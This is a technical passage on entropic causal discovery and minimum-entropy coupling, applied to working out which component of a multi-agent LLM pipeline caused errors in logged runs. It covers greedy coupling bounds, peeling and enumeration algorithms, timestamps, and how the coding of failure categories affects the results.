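An algorithm that finds the minimum-entropy coupling of two distributions can also determine whether some subset of any list of positive numbers adds up to a given target. For example, suppose the numbers are 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2, and the target is 6. Dividing each number by their total gives a distribution P with probabilities 3/12, 3/12, 2/12, 2/12 and 2/12. A second distribution, Q, has two states with probability 6/12 each. No coupling of P and Q can have less entropy than P, which has 2.29 bits. A coupling has exactly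 that entropy if and only if it assigns each probability in P whole to one state of Q, which requires the numbers assigned to the first state to add up to 6. Here 3 + 3 works, so the minimum is 2.29 bits. If no subset added up to the target, the minimum would be higher than the entropy of P.

The proof needs only two distributions, one with just two states. *On the Entropy of Couplings* (Kovačević, Stanojević and Šenk, 2013) showed that, with more states, the problem is hard even when the probabilities are ratios of small whole numbers.

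Small cases can still be solved exactly. Compton, Katz and colleagues (2023), in *Minimum-Entropy Coupling Approximation Guarantees Beyond the Majorization Barrier*, tested several exact algorithms on pairs of distributions. The fastest on the larger cases took an average of 0.09 seconds with 8 states and 9.8 seconds with 10, but more than two minutes with 11. These times are for a cause with two values, and a cause with ten values requires coupling ten distributions at once.

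### The greedy algorithm

Kocaoglu and colleagues therefore use an approximation. Splitting a probability into two smaller pieces always increases entropy, so their algorithm tries to keep large probabilities whole. Its input is one distribution for each value of the supposed cause, and it works as follows:

1. Start an empty list for the probabilities of the noise values.
2. Sort each distribution so that its largest remaining probability comes first.
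3. Compare these largest probabilities across the distributions and let r be the smallest of them. This is the largest piece that the algorithm can take from all of them without splitting it.
4. Add r to the list as the probability of a new noise value. With this noise value, each value of the cause leads to the effect at the top of its own distribution.
5. Subtract r from the top entry of every distribution.
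6. Repeat from step 2 until nothing remains.

The entropy of the finished list is the estimate of the least H(E). Every round uses up at least one entry, and the last round uses up one in every distribution, so with m distributions of n states the algorithm finishes in at most nm − m + 1 rounds, or 91 for ten distributions of ten states. Compton and colleagues (2023) prove that some optimal coupling also has at most nm − m + 1 values, so this limit alone doesn't prevent the algorithm from finding the minimum.

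The greedy algorithm can still miss the minimum. *Entropic Causality and Greedy Minimum Entropy Coupling* (Kocaoglu, Dimakis and colleagues, 2017) proved that the algorithm always finds a local minimum, so no small change to the coupling would lower its entropy, but a very different coupling might have lower entropy. In the subset-sum example, the algorithm first takes 3/12 from each state of Q, then 2/12 from each. That leaves 2/12 in one state of P but only 1/12 in each state of Q, so the algorithm has to split the last piece. The resulting coupling has 2.46 bits of entropy, while the minimum is 2.29.

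### The retriever and the writer

For the pipeline's two error flags, the algorithm needs three rounds. The table shows what remains of each distribution at the start of each round:

| Round | After a retrieval error: wrong, correct | Otherwise: wrong, correct | Piece removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80, 0.20 | 0.05, 0.95 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0, 0.20 | 0.05, 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0, 0.05 | 0.05, 0 | 0.05 |

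The noise therefore has three values, and its entropy is

0.80 × log₂(1/0.80) + 0.15 × log₂(1/0.15) + 0.05 × log₂(1/0.05) ≈ 0.258 + 0.411 + 0.216 ≈ 0.884 bits.

For the reverse direction, we first need the retriever's error rates given the writer's result. In 1,000 runs, both components err in 80, only the retriever errs in 20, only the writer errs in 45, and neither errs in 855. The retriever errs in 80 of the 125 runs where the writer errs (64.0%) and in 20 of the 875 runs where the writer doesn't (2.3%). Coupling (0.640, 0.360) with (0.023, 0.977) gives pieces of 0.640, 0.337 and 0.023, which have an entropy of 1.065 bits.

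The total score adds the entropy of the supposed cause, which is 0.469 bits for the retriever's flag and 0.544 for the writer's. All three rules now give the same answer:

| Rule | Retriever causes writer | Writer causes retriever | Direction indicated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest conditional entropy | 0.722 | 0.943 | Retriever to writer |
| Noise score | 0.884 | 1.065 | Retriever to writer |
| Total score | 1.353 | 1.609 | Retriever to writer |

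With the writer's earlier error rates of 70% and 20%, the first two rules indicated the opposite direction. The retriever could be the true cause in both cases, so a change in how often the writer errs is enough to reverse the direction these rules indicate.

We can check the noise figures exactly, because two binary distributions leave only one quantity free. Let t be the probability that the writer is always wrong, whatever the passage. The data then fix the probabilities of the other three responses at 0.80 − t (follows the passage), 0.15 + t (always correct) and 0.05 − t (reverses it). No probability can be negative, so t lies between 0 and 0.05. Since entropy is concave, its minimum is at one of the endpoints. The entropy is 0.884 bits at t = 0 and 0.992 bits at t = 0.05, so the greedy result is the true minimum. In the reverse direction the endpoints give 1.065 and 1.085 bits, and the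 greedy result is again the lower.

This always happens with two binary distributions. The two endpoints have one piece in common, and the greedy algorithm divides the rest as unevenly as possible, which gives the lower entropy. The difficulty of the general problem therefore doesn't matter for error flags.

In the least-noise model, at t = 0, the writer in 5% of runs errs after a right passage but would have been correct after a wrong one. A writer that errs in those runs regardless of the passage is more plausible, but that model needs more noise, 0.992 bits. Ruling out such reversals in both models would not change the direction, since 0.992 is still less than 1.085. The least-noise model is meant for comparing directions and need not describe how the writer works, so using it to explain a single incident could be misleading.

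### How far the greedy result can be from the minimum

If the log distinguishes several types of error, the greedy result may be too high. In early simulations, Kocaoglu and colleagues coupled n random distributions with n states each. No coupling can have lower entropy than the largest entropy of any single distribution, and the greedy result was never more than 1 bit above that limit.

Compton (2022) later proved, in *A Tighter Approximation Guarantee for Greedy Minimum Entropy Coupling*, that the greedy result is always within log₂ e ≈ 1.44 bits of the minimum. Because the minimum itself is unknown, he compared the greedy result with a lower bound on it. That bound follows from the fact that the k largest pieces of a coupling cannot add up to more than the k largest probabilities in any of its marginals. He also showed that no proof based on this bound can guarantee a gap smaller than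 1.44 bits for an arbitrary number of distributions.

Compton and colleagues (2023) got further with a stronger lower bound, which they call the profile method. It works like this for the forward direction of the example:

1. One of the probabilities to be matched is 0.05. The pieces that make it up cannot be larger than 0.05, so at least 0.05 of the total must consist of pieces no larger than that.
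2. In the same way, the probability of 0.20 means that at least 0.20 of the total must consist of pieces no larger than 0.20.
3. No piece can be larger than 0.80, because the distribution after a retrieval error has no larger probability.
4. A piece of size s contributes s × log₂(1/s) to the entropy. The entropy is therefore at least 0.05 × log₂(1/0.05) + 0.15 × log₂(1/0.20) + 0.80 × log₂(1/0.80) ≈ 0.822 bits.

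The older bound gives 0.722 bits here, while the true minimum is 0.884. Compton and colleagues used the new bound to prove that the greedy algorithm is within 1.22 bits of the minimum for any number of distributions, and within 0.53 bits for two.

The proof for two distributions adds the entropy of the pieces already removed to the lower bound for what remains. This sum starts as the lower bound and ends as the entropy of the greedy coupling. Suppose a round removes a piece of size p and leaves rp of the larger of the two top entries. The sum then grows by at most p × r log₂(1/r) if r is less than 1, and does not grow otherwise. The factor r log₂(1/r) is never more than 0.53. Since the removed pieces add up to 1, the entropy of the greedy coupling is at most 0.53 bits above the lower bound.

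These guarantees are wide compared with the differences that decide a causal direction. In the example, the two directions differ by 0.18 bits, while the guarantees are 0.53 and 1.22 bits. This doesn't matter for error flags, because they can be checked exactly. With ten error types, however, a greedy difference of 0.18 bits could in principle come entirely from the algorithm. In the 64-state simulations described earlier, the two directions typically differed by about 0.3 bits, which is also well within the guarantee.

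Instead of relying on the worst case, the investigator can compare limits computed from the data. The greedy method gives an upper limit on the least noise in one direction, and the profile method gives a lower limit in the other. If the upper limit is below the lower limit, the first direction certainly needs less noise, even though neither minimum is known. In the example, the least forward noise is at most 0.884 bits and the least reverse noise is at least 1.034 bits, so the forward direction needs less. When the two ranges overlap, it would be prudent to report no direction.

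An algorithm with a much smaller error also exists, at least in theory. Compton (2025), in *Efficient ε-approximate minimum-entropy couplings*, proved that one can get within any chosen error ε between 0 and 0.5 bits. His algorithm rounds the probabilities to a limited set of sizes and works through them from the largest down, storing the best solution to each subproblem. For m distributions with n states, its running time is

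n^O(m⁷ · 2⁶ᵐ · log⁴(1/ε) / ε²).

This is polynomial in n as long as m and ε stay fixed. But m is the number of values of the supposed cause, so it grows with n when both variables have more categories. Even for two distributions and an error of 0.1 bits, the expression inside the O in the exponent is about six billion. The result shows that close approximation is possible in theory for a fixed number of distributions, but the greedy algorithm remains the practical choice.

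### How many runs the estimate needs

So far we have treated the probabilities as exact. A real log gives only estimates of them, and their errors carry over to the entropies. Kovačević and colleagues (2013) proved that the minimum entropy of a coupling of two distributions changes continuously with those distributions. Small errors in the probabilities therefore cause small errors in the minimum entropy, but we can't work out from this how many runs are enough.

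For the two error flags, we can roughly estimate how many runs are needed. If the number of runs where only the retriever errs equals the number where only the writer errs, the table is symmetric and every rule gives a tie. Near the example's error rates, the noise score indicates the retriever when there are more writer-only errors than retriever-only errors. In 100 runs, we would expect 2 retriever-only errors and 4.5 writer-only errors, but by chance the retriever-only count would equal or exceed the writer-only count about one time in five. The noise score gives the same answer as unlimited data about 95% of the time with 300 runs, and more than 99% of the time with 1,000. These figures assume that the runs are independent, and we can't tell from them whether the answer for unlimited data is the true direction.

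The general theorems, from Compton and colleagues (2020), assume the same conditions as the identifiability theorem for the noise score, including a random function and a large enough n. For the coupling-based method, they require every conditional probability to be accurate to within about 1/(n² log n). Reaching that accuracy takes on the order of n⁴α⁻² log³ n runs, where α is the probability of the rarest value of either variable. If the cause's distribution is itself drawn at random, its rarest value typically has a probability of about 1/n², and the number of runs needed rises to about n⁸ log⁵ n.

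The test that compares the largest conditional entropies needs only about n² log n runs, because it needs an accurate estimate of the distribution for just one fairly common value of the supposed cause (the crowded bin in the identifiability proof) rather than of the whole table. The test therefore ignores any value that occurs in n runs or fewer.

The theorems don't give the constants that multiply these expressions. With a constant of 1 and base-2 logarithms, the formulas come to:

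| States per variable (n) | Couplings: n⁸ log⁵ n | Conditional entropies: n² log n |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 256 | 4 |
| 10 | About 40 billion | About 330 |
| 40 | About 28 quadrillion | About 8,500 |

The growth in these figures is more informative than their absolute values. Going from 10 states to 40 multiplies the first requirement by about 700,000 and the second by about 26. The values are not recommended sample sizes, because four runs can't establish a causal direction between two flags and neither theorem applies to an n that small.

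One step of the proof for couplings does have an explicit constant. In the most favourable case, where all values are equally common, about 290 million runs are enough to reach the required accuracy for n = 10, and 4.9 trillion for n = 40, with probability at least 1 − 4/n, or 60% and 90%. For n = 2 this bound is negative, so it guarantees nothing. Even with the required accuracy, the theorem allows sampling errors to raise the estimated noise in the true direction by about 3 bits. That is acceptable as n grows without limit, because the noise in the wrong direction grows too, but it is far too large for a difference of 0.18 bits.

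In simulations, the greedy method needs far less data than the n⁸ bound suggests, so the bound is probably very loose. Compton and colleagues (2020) fixed the true noise at about 5.3 bits, the maximum for 40 states, and varied the number of states, n, and the number of samples. With more than 40 states, accuracy rose to 100% as they added samples, and the number of samples needed for 95% accuracy grew roughly in proportion to n. With 20, 30 or 40 states, accuracy levelled off below 100% however many samples they used, because the noise was too large. The greedy method was about 5% more accurate than the test based on conditional entropies, although its theoretical data requirement is much higher. The roughly linear growth was found only above 40 states, so it is not direct evidence about ten error types.

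Rare errors are likely to be the tighter limit in failure logs. Suppose the retriever errs in 10% of runs, and its errors fall into nine equally common types. A log of 1,000 runs then contains about 11 examples of each type, from which the investigator has to estimate how often the writer produces each of its possible results. Getting 100 examples of each type would take about 9,000 runs, all from the same version of the pipeline, because a new prompt or model could change the probabilities being estimated. Merging the nine types into a single error flag would provide 100 examples from the first 1,000 runs, but the investigator could no longer tell the types apart.

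## From two variables to a whole pipeline

The method so far compares two components at a time, but the components left out of a comparison can distort its result. Compton and colleagues (2022) extended the method to whole causal graphs, in which each variable is a node and an arrow runs from each direct cause to its effect. They offer two procedures, one backed by a proof and another that does better in experiments on small graphs. Agent logs also record the order of events, which these procedures don't use and which settles many of the arrows' directions in advance.

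### How a third component misleads the comparison

The planner's message may reach both the retriever and the writer. If we compare only those two, the planner is a common cause, and its errors become part of the noise in both. This violates the method's requirement that the writer's noise be independent of the retriever's errors.

These invented counts for 1,000 runs show what can go wrong:

| Planner | Retriever | Writer correct | Writer wrong |
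|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 850 | 10 |
| Correct | Wrong | 2 | 38 |
| Wrong | Correct | 9 | 1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 18 | 72 |

Suppose the planner influences the retriever and the writer, and the retriever also influences the writer. A planning error raises the retriever's error rate from 4.4% to 90%. It also lowers the chance that the writer repeats a wrong passage, from 95% to 80%, perhaps because the writer can see the odd request in the planner's message.

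If we ignore the planner and add up the rows, the least noise is 0.68 bits for "retriever causes writer" and 0.51 bits for "writer causes retriever". The noise score therefore indicates the wrong direction, and so does the total score. The wrong result comes from the 20 runs in which the retriever erred and the writer didn't, because 18 of them also had a planning error. If we split the runs by whether the planner erred, the comparison gives the right direction in both groups.

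Splitting the runs by every other variable as a precaution can create correlations that weren't there. Suppose a retriever and a calculator err independently, and a checker rejects a draft only if at least one of them has erred. Among the rejected drafts, a correct retrieval then implies a calculator error. An investigator has to know which variables are causes before deciding which to hold fixed, but the method is supposed to identify those causes.

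### Peeling off the sources

Compton and colleagues get around this by starting with the *sources*, the variables that no other recorded variable causes. No recorded variable can be a common cause of a source and something else, so a comparison between a source and anything downstream of it is safe. Their *peeling algorithm* works as follows:

1. Treat all remaining variables as candidate sources.
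2. Test each pair of candidates for independence, holding fixed the sources from earlier rounds. If the two are independent, keep both.
3. If they are dependent, compare the least noise in the two directions and strike out the supposed effect.
4. The candidates that survive are the sources of this round. Add them to the causal order and return to step 1 with the variables that are left.
5. Once every variable has a place in the order, test each pair again, holding fixed all the other variables that come before the later of the two. Draw an arrow from the earlier to the later variable if they are still dependent.

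The algorithm may give the wrong answer when it compares two variables that are not sources, as it did for the retriever and the writer. This does no harm, because whichever variable it rules out is not a source.

On the table above, the noise scores in bits are:

| Runs compared | Pair | First causes second | Second causes first | Struck out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1, all | Planner, retriever | 0.57 | 0.96 | Retriever |
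| Round 1, all | Planner, writer | 1.04 | 1.12 | Writer |
| Round 2, planner correct | Retriever, writer | 0.33 | 0.76 | Writer |
| Round 2, planner wrong | Retriever, writer | 0.92 | 1.00 | Writer |

The order is planner, retriever, writer, which is correct. The last step keeps all three links if we treat the counts as exact. In a real log, the direct link from planner to writer would be the least certain, because the evidence for it is mainly the difference between 38 errors in 40 runs and 72 in 90.

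Compton and colleagues prove that peeling finds the true graph with high probability when each variable has enough possible states, n. As in their two-variable theorem, the functions must be random and the noise entropy must grow more slowly than log log n. The number of variables must also stay fixed as n grows, and each noise variable's probability must be spread over a fixed share of n values. They also assume causal sufficiency and no selection bias in the runs. The number of comparisons grows only with the square of the number of variables.

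The difficult part of the proof is to show that the comparison works between a source and a distant descendant. As in the two-variable case, some value of the descendant must have many almost equally likely causes. Two simple graphs show why it does:

- In a chain, source values that the first function merges stay together at every later step. Some of these groups pick up too much unrelated probability on the way, but with a fixed number of steps at least one group survives to the end.
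- In a diamond, the source influences two variables that both influence a fourth. Without noise, two source values lead to the same pair of intermediate values with a probability of only 1/n². The last function therefore scatters the source values almost independently, much as a single random function would.

The full proof divides any graph into parts that behave like one or the other. A pairwise test that is right only about direct links without a common cause would not be enough. Compton and colleagues give two four-variable graphs that have different sources but for which such a test could return the same answers.

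None of this covers error flags, so the theorem did not guarantee that peeling would succeed on the invented table.

### Trying every graph

The second procedure, *entropic enumeration*, requires a list of which variables are linked. It goes through every way of directing the links without creating a cycle. For each resulting graph, it adds up the least noise needed to generate each variable from its direct causes. A source, which has no causes in the graph, contributes its full entropy. The procedure picks the graph with the smallest sum, so it applies the total score to a whole graph.

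The three fully linked components allow six graphs. With the greedy algorithm, the true graph needs 2.10 bits, the second-best needs 2.33 and reverses every arrow, and the worst needs 2.96. Ten fully linked components would allow 3.6 million graphs, so the procedure is practical only for small or sparsely linked pipelines. No one has yet proved under what conditions it succeeds.

In their experiments, Compton and colleagues gave every method the true *skeleton*, which is the set of links without their directions. They point out that independence tests can find the skeleton with enough data. The results measure how well each method finds the directions of links already known to be real, so a developer who also has to find the links should expect more mistakes.

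With three variables that are all linked, independence tests cannot determine the direction of any arrow, because all six graphs allow the same distributions. In simulations with enough samples, enumeration got such graphs almost entirely right until the noise entropy came close to log n, which is far more noise than the theorem permits. The simulations used 50 random models at each noise level and a source with about 3.3 bits of entropy.

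Enumeration outperformed discrete additive noise models on random graphs with five variables, as it had with three. It made fewer mistakes on the five-variable graphs even when an additive noise model had generated the data. When Compton and colleagues tried different comparisons inside the peeling algorithm, the total score did consistently better than the noise score, although the theorem is about the noise score.

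All of these models had random functions. To test something closer to real mechanisms, Compton and colleagues used bnlearn, a repository of probabilistic networks that researchers have built from real data. They drew samples from each network and checked whether the true graph needed less total entropy than other graphs with the same skeleton. The larger networks have too many possible graphs to list, so they compared the true graph with about 10,000 sampled alternatives, and repeated this on 25 datasets.

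The two largest networks gave opposite results. The true graph often had the least entropy of all the graphs compared for Alarm, which has 46 links, but often had the most for Insurance, which has 52. A developer whose pipeline resembled Insurance would get a clear but wrong answer from the method. Compton and colleagues say they do not understand why the results differ. They also note that many of the bnlearn datasets are binary, which makes them less suitable for peeling. Error flags are also binary, so they have the same limitation.

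### Ordering variables by their remaining randomness

Vo, Le and colleagues (2026) present a newer method for categorical data in *Ordering-based Causal Discovery via Generalized Score Matching*. It works backwards from effects to causes, repeatedly finding and removing a *leaf*, a variable that causes none of the other remaining variables. They assume that if X causes Y, the uncertainty about Y given its direct causes is at least as large as the uncertainty about X given its own. Entropy is one of the measures of uncertainty they allow.

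Under this assumption, the leaf is the variable that remains most uncertain once all the others are known. If a leaf's direct causes are known, the other variables provide no more information about it. A variable that isn't a leaf also has effects, and knowing them further reduces the uncertainty about it.

The invented table violates the assumption. The planner's flag has an entropy of 0.47 bits, the retriever's has 0.28 bits given the planner's, and the writer's has 0.16 bits given both. Using entropy, the rule would pick the planner as the first leaf, because its flag has 0.19 bits of entropy given the other two, compared with 0.16 for the writer's and 0.09 for the retriever's. It would then pick the retriever, so the final order would be writer, retriever, planner, which is the reverse of the true order.

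The same could happen in any pipeline whose later components add few errors and mostly pass on what they receive. With only two variables and entropy as the measure, the rule reduces to choosing the variable with the lower entropy as the cause.

Vo and colleagues used the inferred order to guide existing discovery methods. This made the graphs more accurate in all their simulations and on most of six bnlearn networks, with 10,000 observations each. Sachs and Insurance were the notable exceptions. Vo and colleagues expect more errors when variables early in the order are more uncertain than the later ones, as they are in the table. They did not compare their method with peeling or enumeration.

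### What the order of events settles

Reliable timestamps make much of this work unnecessary, because a later step cannot have caused an earlier one. *Score-Based Causal Discovery with Temporal Background Information* (Larsen, Ekstrøm and Petersen, 2025) sorts the variables into tiers by time and forbids arrows from a later tier to an earlier one, so every link between tiers has a known direction. If four components each act once, one after another, the timestamps leave only one of 24 possible orders, and an entropic comparison adds nothing about direction.

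The tiers also settle the direction of some links between components in the same tier. Suppose the planner runs first, then the retriever and a calculator run at the same time. Independence tests link the planner to the retriever and the retriever to the calculator, but not the planner to the calculator. If the calculator influenced the retriever, the retriever would have two unlinked causes, a pattern the tests would have detected. The arrow must therefore run from retriever to calculator. *Do we become wiser with time?* (2023) points out that such extra arrows can make time order more informative than it first appears.

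Time order does not show whether a link exists. The planner acts before the writer, but its errors might reach the writer only through the retriever. The last step of peeling checks for this with independence tests, which do not use the entropy of the noise.

Records of messages narrow the possibilities further. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs from a log which earlier outputs each step used. If the record is complete, a component cannot have influenced another that received nothing from it, either directly or through other components. But a message does not prove influence, because the recipient may have ignored it.

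A developer could also use known directions to test the low-noise assumption on their own pipeline, which the Tübingen pairs cannot do. They would run the entropic comparison on pairs of components whose order the log already shows and count how often it gets the direction right. The pairs would need to be free of common causes, or the comparison would have to hold those causes fixed.

### Shared memory and unreliable clocks

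Timestamps are less helpful when agents work at the same time on the same data. Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, divides each operation into three phases: the agent reads from shared memory, spends seconds or minutes generating, and then writes its result. In Khan's constructed example, a flight-booking agent reads a travel date of 14 June. While it drafts the reservation, another agent changes the date to 21 June, and the first agent books a flight for the 14th.

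If a log records only writes, the date change appears before the booking, so the booking may seem to have taken it into account. If the log also shows that the flight agent read the date before it changed, the new date cannot have influenced the booking. The direction of influence therefore depends on read times, which a log may not contain.

Sometimes neither agent influences the other. *CoAgent* (2026) describes two agents working on a cluster of servers. One was repairing a faulty software image, and the other was setting up a trial deployment. The first agent scanned the cluster before the trial existed, so its repair missed the trial. The second had read the image before the repair, so it built the trial on the faulty version. The failure came from the timing, so a causal arrow in either direction would be wrong. If the two agents' errors were correlated over many runs, the entropic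 comparison would still give a direction.

*S-Bus* (2026) defines a *structural race condition* as two agents reading the same version of some data and both saving changes based on it, without rereading it in between. With a log of reads and writes, one can easily detect this without judging what the agents wrote.

Without that record, the direction can remain unknown. *Multi-Agent Memory from a Computer Architecture Perspective* (2026) notes that dependencies between agents are usually implicit. According to *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), the last write in a race can also silently overwrite a correct one, and a store that keeps only the latest value then loses the evidence.

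Clocks cause a similar problem. If two machines' clocks differ by more than the time between two events, the log can show the events in the wrong order. *Logical clocks*, introduced by Leslie Lamport, avoid this by counting events instead of measuring time. *Token Coherence* (2026) uses a version with one counter per agent. If agents attach their counters to every message, one event counts as earlier than another only if information could have passed from the first to the second.

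This gives a partial order, in which some pairs of events are unordered. No recorded message or read could have carried influence between two unordered events, so a correlation between them must come from a common cause or an unrecorded channel. The entropic comparison is worth trying only if an unrecorded channel is plausible, for instance when two agents edit the same files and the log omits what they read.

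### Retries and feedback loops

In the remaining case, which is common, the log has accurate timestamps for every step, but each of the investigator's labels summarises a component over a whole run. If the writer can send follow-up queries to the retriever, the arrows between their labels run both ways, so the graph has a cycle.

Peeling, enumeration and the coupling calculation behind them all assume there are no cycles. If the writer and retriever depend on each other, the retriever's flag is R = f(W, E), where W is the writer's flag and E is noise. Anything in E that makes the retriever fail also makes the writer more likely to fail, so the noise is not independent of W, the supposed cause. Ni shows the same problem in a linear model of two variables that influence each other, where ordinary regression in either direction generally fails to recover the causal effect.

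The algorithm would give no warning. Whenever two candidates are dependent, peeling eliminates one, so it always ends with an acyclic graph, whatever the pipeline's structure.

Summary flags also hide details that would help explain a loop. Wang and colleagues group repeated steps too, but they then examine what changed between attempts. They hold the planner responsible if it kept giving the same command despite error messages, and the executing agent responsible if it kept failing while the planner tried new approaches. With one flag per agent, both cases could look the same.

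The usual way to remove a cycle is to *unroll* it, using a separate variable for each turn. The first retrieval R₁ influences the first draft W₁, which influences the second retrieval R₂, and so on. All arrows now point forward in time, so the graph is acyclic. But the turn numbers also give the direction of every arrow, so the entropic comparison is no longer needed to find it.

The remaining question is which links exist, and unrolling makes it much harder to answer. Three components over five turns give 15 variables, so there are 105 pairs to test instead of 3. The last draft could depend on any of 14 earlier flags, which have 16,384 possible combinations. An investigator can make the problem easier by allowing only direct inputs as causes and by assuming that each component behaves the same way on every turn, so that data from different turns can be pooled. That assumption may fail when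 an agent's context fills up with earlier attempts.

Later turns are also rare. If 30% of the runs at each turn continue to the next, only about 8 runs in 1,000 reach the fifth. Those 8 are also unusual, because a run gets that far only after its earlier attempts have failed. Selecting runs by their results can create correlations, just as looking only at rejected drafts did for the retriever and the calculator.

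## Whether the noise in agent pipelines is small enough

When timestamps and messages don't show which of two components influenced the other, the entropic comparison can help only if the true causal direction requires little noise. The amount of noise depends on how randomly the components behave and on how the investigator sorts their text into categories.

### Turning text into categories

A log contains messages, search queries and drafts, but the method needs variables with a limited number of values. Besides the error flags used so far, an investigator can record types of error. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, describes a list of seven recurring errors in tool use, such as too few calls, a wrong argument value or an invented function name. The name of the tool an agent called is already a category. A clustering program can also group outputs with similar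 meanings.

Finer codes need more data. The table assumes 1,000 runs and two components coded in the same way, with an invented number of tools and clusters:

| Code | Categories (n) | Highest possible entropy (log n) | Cells in the joint table | Average runs per cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error flag | 2 | 1 bit | 4 | 250 |
| Error type, including "no error" | 8 | 3 bits | 64 | 16 |
| Tool called | 20 | 4.3 bits | 400 | 2.5 |
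| Cluster of outputs | 50 | 5.6 bits | 2,500 | 0.4 |

Even these averages overstate how much data most cells have, because most runs fall into the few cells where nothing went wrong. With 50 clusters, most cells would be empty, and the estimated noise would largely reflect chance.

The code also determines how random a component appears. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran six models ten times on each of 19 tasks, using simulated tools that always gave the same result for the same input. The sequences of tool names had an average similarity of 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the arguments passed to the tools averaged 0.69. Fewer than 5% of the final answers matched word for word. The gap between the codes is large, though the models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones may be more or less consistent.

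Differences in the arguments did not predict whether an agent succeeded, but differences in the tool sequence did. Runs were correct 90.2% of the time when the sequence was stable and 61.2% when it was not. For tasks like these, an investigator would lose little by recording the tool sequence and ignoring the arguments.

Using the exact text would make the comparison meaningless. Suppose 1,000 runs produce 1,000 different drafts, and the retriever erred in 100 of the runs. Each draft occurs only once, so in the log it determines the retriever's error flag exactly. A model in which the draft causes the retriever's error then needs no noise, while one in the true direction, from retriever to draft, needs at least 9.8 bits. Both scores therefore make the draft look like the cause, as they would any component whose output never repeats.

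A code that is too coarse can be just as misleading. Suppose the retriever fetches the right passage in 90% of runs, one for the wrong year in 6% and one for the wrong company in 4%. The writer never notices a wrong year and copies the wrong figure. It always notices a wrong company and declines to answer, which the investigator doesn't count as an error. The retriever's result fully determines whether the writer errs, so the true direction needs no noise. But if the investigator gives the retriever only an error flag, the writer seems to err at random in 60% of the runs with a retrieval error. The scores, in bits, are:

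| Code for the retriever | Rule | Retriever causes writer | Writer causes retriever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three results | Noise score | 0 | 0.254 |
| Three results | Total score | 0.566 | 0.581 |
| Error flag | Noise score | 0.971 | 0.254 |
| Error flag | Total score | 1.440 | 0.581 |

For the same pipeline, both scores are right with three results and wrong with the flag. Merging categories of the effect can't increase the least noise needed, because a fixed relabelling turns the original effect into the merged one without adding noise. Merging categories of the cause can increase it, because the merged category may hide the difference that determines the effect.

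Published failure codes group many different mistakes under one label. *MCP-Atlas* (2026), a benchmark of tool use, classifies 63.3% of about 6,900 failures as "cognitive" and 36.7% as tool-related. The cognitive group covers misunderstanding the task, stopping before gathering enough evidence, and combining the evidence wrongly. These mistakes could easily have different effects on the next component.

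If a person or another model assigns the codes, their mistakes also count as noise. Suppose a downstream agent's errors always match the upstream agent's, but a judge mislabels 5% of the downstream flags at random. A perfect copy would then appear to need 0.286 bits of noise.

### What the theorems guarantee for a few categories

Error flags need the least data, but the theory is weakest for them. Only four functions map one two-valued variable to another. Two ignore the cause, and the other two copy it or swap its values, so no function can give both values of the cause the same effect and still depend on the cause. The asymmetry that motivates the method therefore doesn't exist between two noiseless flags, and any difference between the directions has to come from the noise. With three values per variable, 18 of the 27 possible functions give two values of the cause the same effect and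 the third a different one.

The theorem of Kocaoglu and colleagues about the number of noise values cannot apply to flags. When the effect has n = 2 possible values, a generic function needs at least two noise values, but the theorem requires fewer than n(n − 1), which is also two. This is a case of Ni's warning about variables with only two categories. With three categories, noise with three, four or five values satisfies both conditions.

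The theorems about entropy have no such contradiction, but their guarantees are very weak when n is small. If the cause is spread fairly evenly over its categories, Compton and colleagues (2020) guarantee that the wrong direction needs at least 0.25 log log n bits of noise, minus a constant whose size they don't give. The first term grows slowly:

| Categories (n) | log log n | 0.25 log log n, before subtracting the constant |
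|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.73 | 0.43 |
| 40 | 2.41 | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 3.32 | 0.83 |

This term does not reach even 1 bit until there are 65,536 categories. The later theorem by Compton and colleagues (2022) also holds only for "sufficiently large" n and does not specify the constants. For any code that an investigator could realistically use, only experiments can provide evidence that the method works.

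### The limit in simulations and a check for logs

In the simulations with 40 categories described earlier, both scores were almost always right with noise up to about 0.8 log n. They are most useful above about 0.2 log n, where the simpler rule of naming the higher-entropy variable as the cause fails.

Compton and colleagues (2020) also simulated pairs in which one variable had 40 categories and the other had 20 or 5. The limit was then about 0.8 times the logarithm of the smaller number, or 1.9 bits for a variable with five categories. An error flag has two values, so the same proportion would give a limit of 0.8 bits. This is an extrapolation, because the experiment used random functions and no variable with fewer than five categories.

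An investigator can use the proportion as a rough check on a log:

1. For each value x of the supposed cause that occurs often enough, calculate H(Y|X = x).
2. Take the largest of these entropies and divide it by log n, where n is the smaller number of categories.
3. Do the same in the other direction.
4. If both ratios are above 0.8, report no direction.

The largest conditional entropy is a lower limit on the noise. A ratio above 0.8 therefore shows that a direction needs too much noise, but a direction with a lower ratio may need too much as well. In the earlier example where the writer errs in 80% of the runs with a retrieval error and 5% of the others, the forward ratio is 0.722, but the forward direction needs at least 0.884 bits of noise. A stricter check would divide the greedy algorithm's result by log n, which is close to how Compton and colleagues decide when to abstain.

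Even the more lenient version is hard for error flags to meet, because a flag has more than 0.8 bits of entropy whenever the error rate is between about 24% and 76%. To pass in the forward direction, a downstream agent must have an error rate outside that range both in runs with an upstream error and in runs without one. An agent that catches half of the bad inputs it receives therefore fails the check.

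Even among the Tübingen pairs that passed a limit of 0.8 log n, 26% to 38% of the decisions were wrong.

### Two pipelines with the same table

Even a perfect record of error flags can leave the direction undecided. Suppose agents A and B produce these results in 1,000 runs:

| | B correct | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A correct | 630 | 270 |
| A wrong | 0 | 100 |

At least two simple pipelines fit the table. In the first, A is upstream and errs in 10% of runs. Its errors always spread to B, which also errs by itself in 30% of the remaining runs. In the second, B is upstream and errs in 37% of runs. About 27% of its errors spread to A, which never errs by itself.

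If A causes B, B always errs after an error by A, so that part of the table needs no noise. The noise only has to reproduce B's 30% error rate in the other runs, which takes 0.881 bits. If B causes A, A never errs unless B does, so the noise only has to reproduce the 27% of errors that spread. This takes 0.842 bits. The total score adds the entropy of the cause, which is 0.469 bits for A and 0.951 for B:

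| Rule | A causes B | B causes A | Direction indicated | Correct for |
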